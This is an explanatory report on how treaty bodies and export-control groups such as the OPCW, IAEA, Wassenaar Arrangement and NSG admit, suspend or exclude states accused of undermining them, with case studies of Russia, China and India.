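# Admitting or excluding states with records of undermining international institutions, from arms control to AI agreements

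## What does it mean to undermine an institution, and how can a state be kept out?

A multilateral security regime is a treaty body or standing group through which several states limit weapons or sensitive technology. Its members sometimes have to decide whether to admit a government that some of them believe has broken, blocked or weakened such a body before. They can admit it and hope that the rules hold, or keep it out and give up what its membership would have brought, such as its signature, access for inspectors and some influence over what its companies sell abroad.

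Russia, China and the United States have all been accused of undermining international institutions. The choice between admitting and excluding such states also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where an agreement might limit advanced chips, the data centres that house them or the most capable models. The practical question is when excluding such a state makes a security agreement work better.

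### Treaty bodies, export-control groups and negotiating forums

A treaty body administers a treaty that is already in force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its parties to make, hold or use chemical weapons. All parties meet at an annual conference. A council of 41 states supervises the staff and promotes compliance, as the OPCW's *Executive Council* page explains. The parties elect its members for two-year terms, considering geography, the importance of each country's chemical industry, and political and security interests. Every party has the right to serve in rotation.

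An export-control group is a looser, informal arrangement among supplier states, which agree which sensitive goods to license so that a buyer refused by one state cannot simply go to another. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses but can also go into weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the scope and membership of the four main groups in June 2026.

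| Group | Founded | What it covers | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear equipment, materials and technology | Member | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods usable for chemical and biological weapons | Outside | Applied, outside | Member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and related goods | Member | Applied, outside | Member |
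| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | Member | Applied, outside | Member |

Members of export control regimes write guidelines and keep control lists, which each government applies through its own law. Many non-members also use the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members but no treaty, and so no formal means of enforcing compliance, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The arrangement succeeded CoCom, a committee of 17 countries that restricted exports to communist states from 1950 to 1994, and now includes Russia.

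In a negotiating forum, states meet to write a treaty rather than administer one. The standard example is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose rules of procedure (2003) open it to the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others.

The effect of exclusion depends on what a state is excluded from. A country that loses its seat on the OPCW's council is still bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention and may not make chemical weapons. A supplier state outside an export-control group may sell whatever its own law and its other treaties permit. A government left out of a negotiation can decline to sign the resulting agreement, which then does not bind it.

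### Consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so each member has a veto. Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by two United Nations disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), points out that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, and put its reservations on record. The United States did so in July 2025, when it let a UN working group on cybersecurity adopt its final report but dissociated itself from four passages, including references to gender and to the UN's development goals.

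Under majority voting, a decision passes once enough members favour it, even if others object. The UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament often decides this way. At its eightieth session, it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted.

Some bodies have rules for both consensus and voting. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, hold regular conferences to review it. If a conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, its president can wait 48 hours and then call a vote. A text needs the support of two thirds of the states present and voting, including at least a majority of the states taking part in the conference. No review conference has ever adopted a decision this way. Ebo and Prizeman report that most governments think a text passed over objections would be politically weak, and that nobody could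 carry it out if the objectors were the states with nuclear weapons.

Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament requires consensus for all its decisions, including the programme of work it must agree on every year. Amending the rules also requires a decision of the Conference, so any member can block an attempt to remove its veto. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

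### Five kinds of conduct

To undermine a body, in the sense that matters here, is to violate its rules, block its work, attack its staff or leadership, leave it in order to weaken it, or build a rival to displace it. It is always an accusation that somebody makes. Recent examples of each:

- Violating: Ukraine accuses Russia of using banned chemicals against its troops, in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention.
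- Blocking: on the last day of the 2022 NPT review conference, Russia broke consensus on the final document over language about Ukraine.
- Attacking staff or leadership: in 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and expelled inspectors after years of work on site, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*.
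- Leaving: in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities.
- Building a rival: a bill announced in Iran's parliament in March 2026 would take the country out of the NPT and support a new treaty with like-minded states, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026).

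Breaking an institution's rules and undermining the institution call for different responses, because the governments concerned want different things. A violator may still want the body to exist. Russia has kept running for a seat on the OPCW's council, and its delegation head promised the other parties "constructive cooperation" (Lysogorsky, 2025, *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation*). Such a state can be acting out of self-interest. Modarres, an analyst interviewed about Iran by the German broadcaster DW in August 2026, argued that Tehran does better by staying in the NPT and limiting inspections than by withdrawing. Staying lets it keep others guessing about its capabilities, whereas withdrawal would turn a dispute over compliance into an open declaration of intent.

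A blocker, by contrast, may keep every rule. A state that objects in the Conference on Disarmament is using a right that rule 18 gives to every member, and it is hard to punish a government for that without changing the rule for everyone. Ebo and Prizeman note that other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, so that a position with several quiet supporters looks like one country's obstinacy. The United States has also been a blocker. In 2015 it declined to support the NPT review conference's final text over a dispute about a planned conference on the Middle East.

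When a state leaves an institution, the other members have little left to withhold, because it has already given up its seat. Its motive is also harder to establish. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the reason that the 66 bodies no longer serve American interests. That may reflect a wish to save money and avoid obligations, a wish to see the bodies fail, or some of both. Under the definition above, the withdrawal would count as undermining only if it was at least partly meant to make the bodies fail.

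A majority of states can be accused of undermining an institution by building a rival to it. In 2017 a conference held outside the forums that decide by consensus voted 122 to 1, with one abstention, to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters wanted to press the nuclear powers to disarm. France, one of those powers, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the treaty "tends to undermine the very foundations of multilateralism".

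Some conduct fits none of the five neatly. SIPRI criticizes China for imposing export controls on critical minerals suddenly, and sometimes withdrawing them quickly, without clear technical reasons. It criticizes the United States for using controls as bargaining chips in trade talks, and for reportedly restricting its officials' travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. Governments have a right to set their own controls, and the export-control groups have no binding rule against either practice, but SIPRI worries that both erode the trust the groups depend on.

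### Degrees of exclusion

Exclusion covers any step that keeps a state from full participation. The mildest is not inviting it, which a host or group of founders can do without a vote or a finding against it. The 2023 dispute over whether Britain should invite China to its AI safety summit was about this step.

Members can also refuse to admit a state that applies. In a group that works by consensus, they don't have to reject the application formally, because any one member can block it for as long as it withholds agreement. China applied to the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. According to SIPRI, the applications stalled because members were concerned about China's proliferation record, and China's interest then declined.

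Members of an institution can keep another member off its governing council by not electing it. The OPCW's council reserves seats for each region, and a regional group that agrees on its candidates can avoid a contest. In November 2025 the Eastern European group could not agree, so the parties voted and chose Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine over Armenia and Russia, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, from Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. Slovenia received 122 votes, Slovakia 107 and Russia 51, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. A year later Russia received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. This was Russia's fourth failure in a row, according to the headline of a Ukrainian news report, bigmir)net's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місця у Виконавчій раді ОЗХЗ* (2026). Russia remains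 a party to the convention and can still speak and vote in the annual conference.

Suspension goes further: the state loses some membership rights, such as voting, but keeps its obligations. Syria was suspended in this way at the OPCW until July 2026, when it regained its rights, according to its state news agency (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). Expulsion ends membership and can end the state's obligations along with its rights, which is one reason to hesitate over it. Expulsion is also rare, and the best-known case is the League of Nations' expulsion of the Soviet Union in December 1939, after the Soviet attack on Finland.

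Finally, the other members can let the state stay a member and move the work to another forum. In 1996, the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty banning nuclear tests but could not adopt it by consensus, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India opposed. Russia went along, but wrote beforehand that the move must not set a precedent. Similarly, since 2022 some commentators have proposed new arrangements among fewer suppliers because Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Bypassing comes last here because it usually follows the failure of another measure. It is not the harshest step in law, since the state keeps all its formal rights, including its veto in the original forum, although that forum has less to decide.

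### Who applies the label

Usually no neutral court can decide whether a state has undermined an institution. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and a broad charge of bad faith towards an institution is hard to bring before it. In practice, that judgment comes from rivals, a vote or an investigation.

Rivals have obvious motives for accusing each other of undermining an institution. After the OPCW election of November 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argued that a state which systematically violates the convention cannot oversee how others carry it out. The principle is reasonable, but Ukraine was at war with Russia, the state he had in mind. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, had called an earlier defeat "clear evidence of the crisis" in the organisation, according to TASS's *Russia fails to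 get seat at OPCW Executive Council*. Теляшев (2026), in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, a report for Russian state media, wrote that Tarabrin complained after the 2026 vote that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the council, in effect changing the principles of the convention.

The vote carries more weight than either man's word because well over a hundred governments took part. It is good evidence that Russia lacks support in the OPCW, but much weaker evidence that Russian forces used chemical weapons, because delegates were choosing among candidates and might have voted for Estonia for unrelated reasons.

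Investigations come closest to establishing facts, at least when the investigators do not work for one of the parties. Ukrainian authorities have finished an inquiry into nine Russian soldiers over at least 14 chemical attacks, a serious allegation but still one side's case. The IAEA has its own inspectors, but the governments on its board decide whether their findings amount to a violation. In June 2025 the board voted to declare Iran in violation of its obligations under the NPT, and Israel began air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of siding with Western countries and giving Israel a justification, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). The following month Iran's president signed a law suspending the inspectors' access until the security of the sites is guaranteed, which removed the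 best independent means of testing either side's claims.

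## What do the rules allow?

If members of an international body believe a state has broken the body's rules, they can take only the measures against it that the founding text permits. These texts differ on who decides, on what grounds and by what majority, and some provide no way to remove a member.

### The United Nations and the IAEA

Under Article 4 of the UN Charter, a new member must be a "peace-loving" state that is "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. Article 5 allows the General Assembly to suspend a member, but only after the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against it. Article 6 allows the Assembly to expel a member that has "persistently violated the Principles" of the Charter.

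Each of these steps needs a recommendation from the Security Council. According to a United Nations survey of Charter practice, the International Court of Justice observed in 1962 that the Council only recommends suspension or expulsion and the Assembly decides. But the Assembly cannot act without that recommendation, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Inter Press Service's *United Nations & its Leadership Challenged by an Existential Crisis* (2022) describes expelling Russia as "almost impossible" for this reason. The same applies to China and the United States. All three can also veto the enforcement action that must come before suspension, and they can use the veto to protect an ally.

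The Assembly has kept governments out of its work without using either article. It rejected the credentials of apartheid South Africa's delegates, a step that needs no recommendation from the Security Council. In 1992 the Security Council considered that Yugoslavia had ceased to exist, and that Serbia and Montenegro, which claimed its seat, would have to apply as a new member. The Assembly then barred Serbia and Montenegro from taking part in its work. According to a later United Nations survey, some governments called the decision a de facto expulsion, and Tanzania called it a very dangerous precedent. The UN's Legal Counsel held that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. By settling the question of who was entitled to the seat, members avoided having to agree on a persistent violation.

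The IAEA's Statute provides for suspension but not expulsion. Under Article XIX, the General Conference of all members may suspend a state that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, including one on inspections. The Board of Governors must first recommend suspension by a simple majority of the governors voting. The conference must then approve it by two thirds of the members present and voting. No government has a veto at either stage.

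The Board can take milder measures. It calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to the Security Council. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of equipment. Its finding against Iran in June 2025 did not by itself remove any of Iran's membership rights.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out expulsion. Under Article VIII, every party belongs to the OPCW and "shall not be deprived of its membership". That makes sense for a weapons ban, because inspectors most need to see the factories of a state that has used chemical weapons.

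The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* sets out the steps members can take when a state fails to comply. The Executive Council first asks the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state misses it, the council may recommend that the annual conference "restrict or suspend" the state's rights until it complies. The council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. The conference needs two thirds of those present and voting, after a 24-hour delay in which the chair seeks consensus. If the convention's purpose could be seriously damaged, the conference may also recommend collective measures, such as the restrictions on chemical transfers to Syria that the OPCW (2023) announced. It can refer grave cases to the UN.

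The conference first used the suspension clause in April 2021, in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office, but kept all its obligations. It would regain these rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure asked of it. In November 2025, with a new government in Damascus, the conference loosened that condition. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), it let the council decide on restoring Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made", and added that this created no precedent. Members can therefore loosen a condition for readmission after setting it.

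Keeping a state off the OPCW's council is much easier than suspending it. In a contested election, such as the ones Russia lost, the rules of procedure require only a secret ballot and a simple majority, and nobody has to allege a breach or give a reason. The IAEA's members could not easily do the same, because the outgoing Board reserves ten seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The United States, Russia and China can expect to be among them whatever other governments think of their conduct.

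### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the law of treaties

The NPT has no clause on suspending or expelling a party, so parties that want to act against a violator have to go through the IAEA or the Security Council. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough.

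They could also turn to the general law of treaties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Vienna Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. For a treaty with many parties, Article 60 offers three responses:

- The other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either in their relations with the violator or among all the parties.
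- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A secret arms build-up could do this, since every state that kept its promise would then be exposed.

A government that wants to use Article 60 must normally notify the other parties and wait at least three months. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If the treaty has its own rules for handling a breach, those still apply.

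Article 60 suits an exchange of trade concessions better than a weapons ban. If one country stops lowering its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs, and the loss may persuade it to comply. But if the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention terminated it in their relations with a state that had used sarin, they would release that state from the convention's ban on sarin and from inspections by the OPCW. Other rules of international law against chemical weapons would still apply to it. Termination also requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties, so any ally of the violator among them could block it.

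### Export-control groups

The export-control groups have rules for admitting states but none for expelling them. The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms* lists the main factors that members consider when a state applies: whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it already uses the group's control lists, whether its export controls are fully effective, and whether it adheres to nonproliferation treaties and regimes. One objection can block even an applicant that meets every criterion.

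The consensus rule protects states from expulsion once they are admitted. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that there is no mechanism for expulsion and that removing Russia would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. The other three groups also work by consensus and have no expulsion procedure. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would not help either, because the convention covers only treaties and Wassenaar's commitments are political. A mistaken admission therefore lasts until the state chooses to leave, which gives members a good reason to be careful about applicants.

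### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), worked by consensus but found a way to act against a member. It included the states of Europe, the Soviet successor states, the United States and Canada. In January 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up in war, their ministers agreed in Prague that in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments, the others could act without the consent of the state concerned. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) limits such action to political declarations and other political steps outside that state's territory, so the ministers could not use the exception to send a mission into a country that refused one.

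The participating states used the rule against Yugoslavia in two stages. On 12 May 1992 a committee of senior officials decided that until 30 June it would act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent (Perry 1998, *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*). Yugoslavia kept its seat but lost its veto on that subject. In a statement that the United Nations circulated, it protested that others were turning a forum for dialogue into one "for accusations and punishment". The war went on, and on 8 July the officials barred Yugoslavia from the Helsinki summit and later meetings.

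Perry notes that while suspended, Yugoslavia still had to honour its commitments and pay its share of the budget, 0.55 per cent from 1993. Its delegates could not attend meetings, but they received documents and could circulate their own. The officials had meant to review the suspension by 13 October 1992, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000. This suspension is the only time participating states have used the exception, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*.

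The rule sets aside only the target state's veto, so any other member can still block a suspension. Russia could have blocked Yugoslavia's in 1992 but did not, although Perry counts it among Yugoslavia's traditional allies and it later favoured Yugoslavia's return. When Ukraine called for Russia's suspension from the OSCE in June 2022, an objection from Belarus alone would have been enough to prevent it.

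### Counting the vote on Syria

The OPCW's conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria in 2021, with 34 states abstaining. Under the organisation's rules of procedure, abstaining members count as not voting, so 85 per cent of voting members supported the proposal, above the two thirds required.

Under other rules the same votes would have produced a different result.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
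|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes for and against (the OPCW conference) | 87 of 102, or 85% | Passes |
| Two thirds, counting abstentions | 87 of 136, or 64% | Fails |
| Two thirds of all 193 members | 87 of 193, or 45% | Fails |
| Consensus minus one | 14 objections besides Syria's | Fails |
| Consensus | 15 objections | Fails |

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an objection from any one of the 42 members would have stopped the decision against Syria. The proposal would also have failed at the United Nations. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) lists Russia and China among the states opposed, and either could have vetoed the Security Council's recommendation.

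With 87 states in favour of the 2021 proposal in the OPCW, Syria's supporters needed 44 votes against to defeat it. They had 15, so 29 of the 34 abstaining states would have had to join them. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench, compares the result with a 2018 vote to set up a team to identify users of chemical weapons. Eight states that voted against the team abstained in 2021. Abstaining lets a government avoid taking sides, but under this rule it makes the proposal easier to pass than a vote against would.

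FDD (2024), another Washington think tank, concludes that Russia and its partners have been able to delay major OPCW decisions but not block them. The drawback is that a minority of members can suspend another member. In one suspension vote, 57 states were absent, unregistered or unable to vote because of unpaid dues, and only 11 of the 52 African members voted in favour. The Trench warns that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America may become reluctant to vote if they see such disputes as a contest between East and West.

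### What each body permits

The table compares each body's formal powers. "No provision" means that members have no procedure for forcing a state to leave, though they could still try to negotiate its departure.

| Body | Refuse admission | Keep off the council | Suspend | Expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Yes, with the Security Council's recommendation | Elected seats only | Yes, after Security Council action | Yes, with the Security Council's recommendation |
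| IAEA | Yes | Elected seats only | Yes, by two thirds | No provision |
| OPCW | No, every party is a member | Yes, by election | Yes, by two thirds | Forbidden |
| NPT | No, open to all states | No council | No provision | No provision |
| Export-control groups | Yes, by one objection | No council | No provision | No provision |
| CSCE/OSCE | Yes, by one objection | All states take part | Yes, by consensus minus one | No provision |

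### Why a record elsewhere rarely counts

Most suspension clauses apply only to a breach of the body's own rules. The OPCW's members can act on violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA's members can act on violations of its Statute and related agreements. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is therefore not in itself a ground for suspension from the OPCW, and neither is the American withdrawal from 66 other organisations or China's sudden use of export controls on minerals.

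There are good reasons to draft the clauses this narrowly. A government that joins a treaty accepts certain obligations and the penalties for breaking them, but does not agree to a general review of its conduct. The body's staff can also investigate a breach of its own rules. OPCW inspectors can test samples for sarin, but they have no special competence to judge a trade dispute or a state's motive for leaving another organisation. A narrow ground also lets a state regain its standing, because it can declare a hidden stockpile but cannot undo its past conduct in another forum. Self-interest probably matters too, since governments with contested records, including all the major powers, have little reason to write a clause that others could use against them.

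A state's wider record counts mainly when it applies to join. The UN Charter requires applicants to be "peace-loving", and the IAEA's members must consider whether an applicant is able and willing to act in line with the Charter's purposes and principles. Wassenaar's members look at adherence to other treaties. Of the clauses on existing members, Article 6 of the Charter has the broadest grounds because it covers violations of the Charter's principles, which include the ban on the use of force. But the veto prevents its use in the cases that matter most.

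Of the five kinds of undermining, these clauses clearly cover only rule violations. Attacking staff can also be a breach, since members of both the IAEA and the OPCW promise to respect the staff's international character and not to seek to influence them. The clauses cover blocking less clearly, though the OPCW's council may consider "abuse of the rights" that the convention gives its parties, which might include deliberate obstruction. Withdrawal is a right under the NPT and the IAEA Statute, and none of these texts prohibits building a rival institution.

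## How have export-control groups decided whom to admit?

Members of an export-control group cannot expel a state once they have let it in, so they can demand the most from it while it is still applying. Russia applied while it was selling arms to Iran, China applied while Chinese companies were supplying Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, and India applied after testing nuclear weapons outside the NPT. The United States never had to apply and face such scrutiny, because it helped to found all four groups.

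Members have wide discretion over whom to admit. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that the regime has no formal list of criteria. Its members look at an applicant's export controls, enforcement and commitment to nonproliferation. But each government also considers its own interests, and bilateral disputes and trades over unrelated matters have clearly influenced some decisions. The discussions are confidential, which makes motives hard to prove.

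Members also disagree about what a group is for. If they admit every important supplier, the group covers more of the market, but its members agree on less. *Multilateral export controls*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the Australia Group as the model of a small, like-minded membership. It places the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement between that approach and admitting every important supplier, because they let Russia in.

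### Russia and the replacement of CoCom

By 1993 the members of CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, wanted to close it, partly because they feared losing business. According to *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999), the American government had also concluded that the embargo was slowing market reform in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work. But the Gulf War of 1991 had shown how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, and the same governments wanted a new group to restrain sales to countries like Iraq. Russia exported too many arms for them to leave it out.

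Russia's path to joining the MTCR in 1995 began with a dispute over rocket engines. A Russian agency had a contract worth about $350 million to sell India engines and the technology to build more. India said they were for launching satellites, but American officials suspected a military use. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both countries' space organisations. A year later it threatened more, while offering Russia a share of the commercial space business that officials valued in the billions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze the contract, withhold the know-how and bring its export controls into line with the MTCR's.

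India still got seven engines but not the technology, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported in The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Indian space scientists said they already had the drawings. Press reports collected in the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* also describe Russian help with an Indian submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s onwards. Russia did make a concession on the engines, but it did so two years before it joined, under sanctions and with money on offer, so membership was one part of a larger bargain.

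Governments found it harder to agree on whether to admit Russia to CoCom's successor. Russia said in January 1994 that it wanted to join, but the United States blocked it as long as it sold arms to Iran, which had bought at least $2 billion of Russian aircraft, tanks and submarines over five years. European governments and Japan worried less about Iran and thought a group without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They were ready to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later. In December 1994 the United States reportedly pressed to start without Russia, but the Europeans refused, so the group could not start.

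Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, settled the matter in a confidential memorandum in June 1995. Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish existing deliveries by the end of 1999. It also handed over a list of the pending deals so that it could not later pass off new sales as old ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*. In return, the United States supported Russia as a founding member and agreed not to impose sanctions over the listed deals, having judged that they did not require sanctions. Russia refused to give up a $1 billion sale of two nuclear reactors to Iran, the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Stop Selling Arms to Iran* (1995) reported.

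Russia's negotiating position improved once the group existed. At the first full meeting, in April 1996, the delegates argued about undercutting, where one member sells a buyer something that another has refused to sell. Most wanted members to notify the others when they licensed such a sale, but Russia objected. The United States refused to go ahead with the secretariat until Russia agreed, which it did in July. In December 1999 the United States proposed banning undercutting, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

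Wassenaar's rules are much looser than CoCom's. A CoCom member could veto another member's exports to communist countries, whereas each Wassenaar government makes its own licensing decisions. Russia's admission explains only part of that difference. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the founding governments seemed to want controls as strong as CoCom's, and France and Germany also opposed an American proposal for advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions.

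Russia partly kept its promise on Iran. It missed the 1999 deadline, and *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese 2000) reports that it sold Iran about $200 million of weapons between 1996 and 1999. In November 2000 Russia announced that it would withdraw from the agreement. The foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, blamed American publicity about the memorandum, but an American official called that explanation a pretext. The State Department still maintained that the deal had limited the number and quality of weapons reaching Iran. The fall from $2 billion in five years to $200 million in four fits that view, though the two figures may not measure the same things and Iran was still receiving weapons it had ordered earlier. When Russia withdrew, the United States threatened sanctions, but it could not threaten Russia's place in Wassenaar.

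### China and the reactors in Pakistan

Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has barred its members from nuclear trade with countries, such as Pakistan, that do not accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. The rule exempts contracts that a supplier signed before it joined the group.

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004. On 5 May it signed a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and on 28 May the group admitted it. According to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), American officials had argued fiercely over whether to support China. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, told a congressional committee that membership would give many governments influence over China's nuclear exports. He added that China had not obstructed the Zangger Committee, an older body on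 nuclear trade. But he conceded that the administration had not seen the Chashma contract or received full information about the other projects that China wanted to exempt.

In October 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan. According to Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, people present in 2004 said China had told the Nuclear Suppliers Group that it would sell Pakistan no reactors beyond the first two. China maintained that the new sale followed from an earlier agreement. Its foreign ministry cited one from 2003, while World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces the claim to a 1985 accord. If a general cooperation agreement counts as a contract, the exemption for earlier contracts has no obvious end. The Arms Control Association, cited in the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan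 under NSG norms*, holds that members widely understood the exemption to cover only the first two reactors.

The United States said that China needed the group's approval and that it would vote no, but China did not ask for approval. Other members raised the matter at the 2010 meeting and again in 2011, but Hibbs found that they had no common response. China later helped build more reactors at Karachi, and one of its officials reportedly confirmed that it was involved in as many as six projects in Pakistan, according to the Indian defence institute IDSA.

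China fairly clearly stretched the exemption. The evidence that it broke an explicit promise is weaker, because it rests on accounts from unnamed participants in a closed meeting. Russia, by contrast, had listed its arms deals with Iran in writing. The list did not stop Russia from making other deliveries, but it made them easier to identify. For example, Iran began receiving five transport helicopters in 2000 that were reportedly not on the list. The NSG's members admitted China without publishing a similar list.

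Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group seems to have changed China's nuclear exports very little. The Chashma reactors it supplied to Pakistan were under IAEA inspection, but China had already promised in 1996, before joining, to supply only inspected facilities. As a member, China had to explain its sales in terms of the group's rules, and other governments could question it every year, but it also gained a veto over the group's decisions.

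### China outside the other groups

China was not among Wassenaar's founders. American officials said they and their allies were concerned about its arms exports to Iran and Pakistan. The MTCR's Polish chairman did invite China to take part, and announced three rounds of talks for 2004. Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* quotes an American official at the time as saying that China had "ongoing problems of enforcement". China applied that year. Russia supported the application, but the United States and several other members did not. China had stopped selling complete missiles by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, but members turned it down because they believed Chinese companies were still supplying missile technology to countries such as North Korea.

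China had adopted much of the MTCR's system in stages without being a member, as the dates in Kan's history show.

| American sanctions | China's step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991, on two companies | Tentatively promised in November 1991 and February 1992 to follow the MTCR | Waived the sanctions in March 1992 |
| August 1993, on the aerospace ministry and its companies | Repeated the promise in October 1994 | Waived the sanctions in November 1994 |
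| Due in 2000, over missiles sold to Pakistan | Pledged in November 2000 not to help others build nuclear-capable missiles | Agreed the same day to waive the sanctions |
| September 2001, on one company | Published missile export rules and a control list in August 2002 | Welcomed the rules but kept the sanctions |

China took each step after the United States had imposed sanctions or was about to, and the first three brought a waiver. It published the 2002 rules shortly before a summit with President George W. Bush. This suggests China was mainly responding to American pressure and looking after its relations with Washington. The prospect of membership may have helped too. According to a leaked 1998 White House memo, officials proposed backing China's entry to the MTCR in exchange for effective missile controls. But China made all these changes before it applied.

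The changes were also incomplete. China said in 2003 that its control lists were almost the same as those of the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group. But its missile rules left out the MTCR's strong presumption against exporting the most sensitive items. An American intelligence report covering 2011 found that Chinese companies were still supplying Pakistan with missile-related goods. Sanctions did not stop them either, since about half of the Chinese firms and individuals the Bush administration penalised were repeat offenders. By 2006 some state arms companies had begun asking for American training in export controls, which Kan sees as a sign that sanctions worked. Yet one of those companies, NORINCO, tried to sell weapons to Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011 despite UN sanctions on Libya.

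Nobody can know how China would have behaved inside the MTCR. Supporters of its membership argued that it would cooperate more if it helped write the rules. It would also have received the other members' notices of refused licences, so its officials could have known when a buyer had already been refused elsewhere. Critics replied that China would gain access to intelligence and be able to obstruct the group's work, and that American law would exempt it from some missile sanctions. The last objection is serious, because sanctions are the most likely cause of the progress China had made. Its nuclear exports provide a rough comparison. China kept supplying Pakistan with reactors after it joined the NSG, and it stopped selling complete missiles without ever joining the MTCR, so membership probably did not decide its conduct.

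### India and the missing treaty

Supplier states created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and India was a target of export controls for decades. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Chaurasiya (2024), writing in an Indian defence journal, calls India's nonproliferation record "impeccable", by which Indians usually mean that the country has not passed weapons technology to others.

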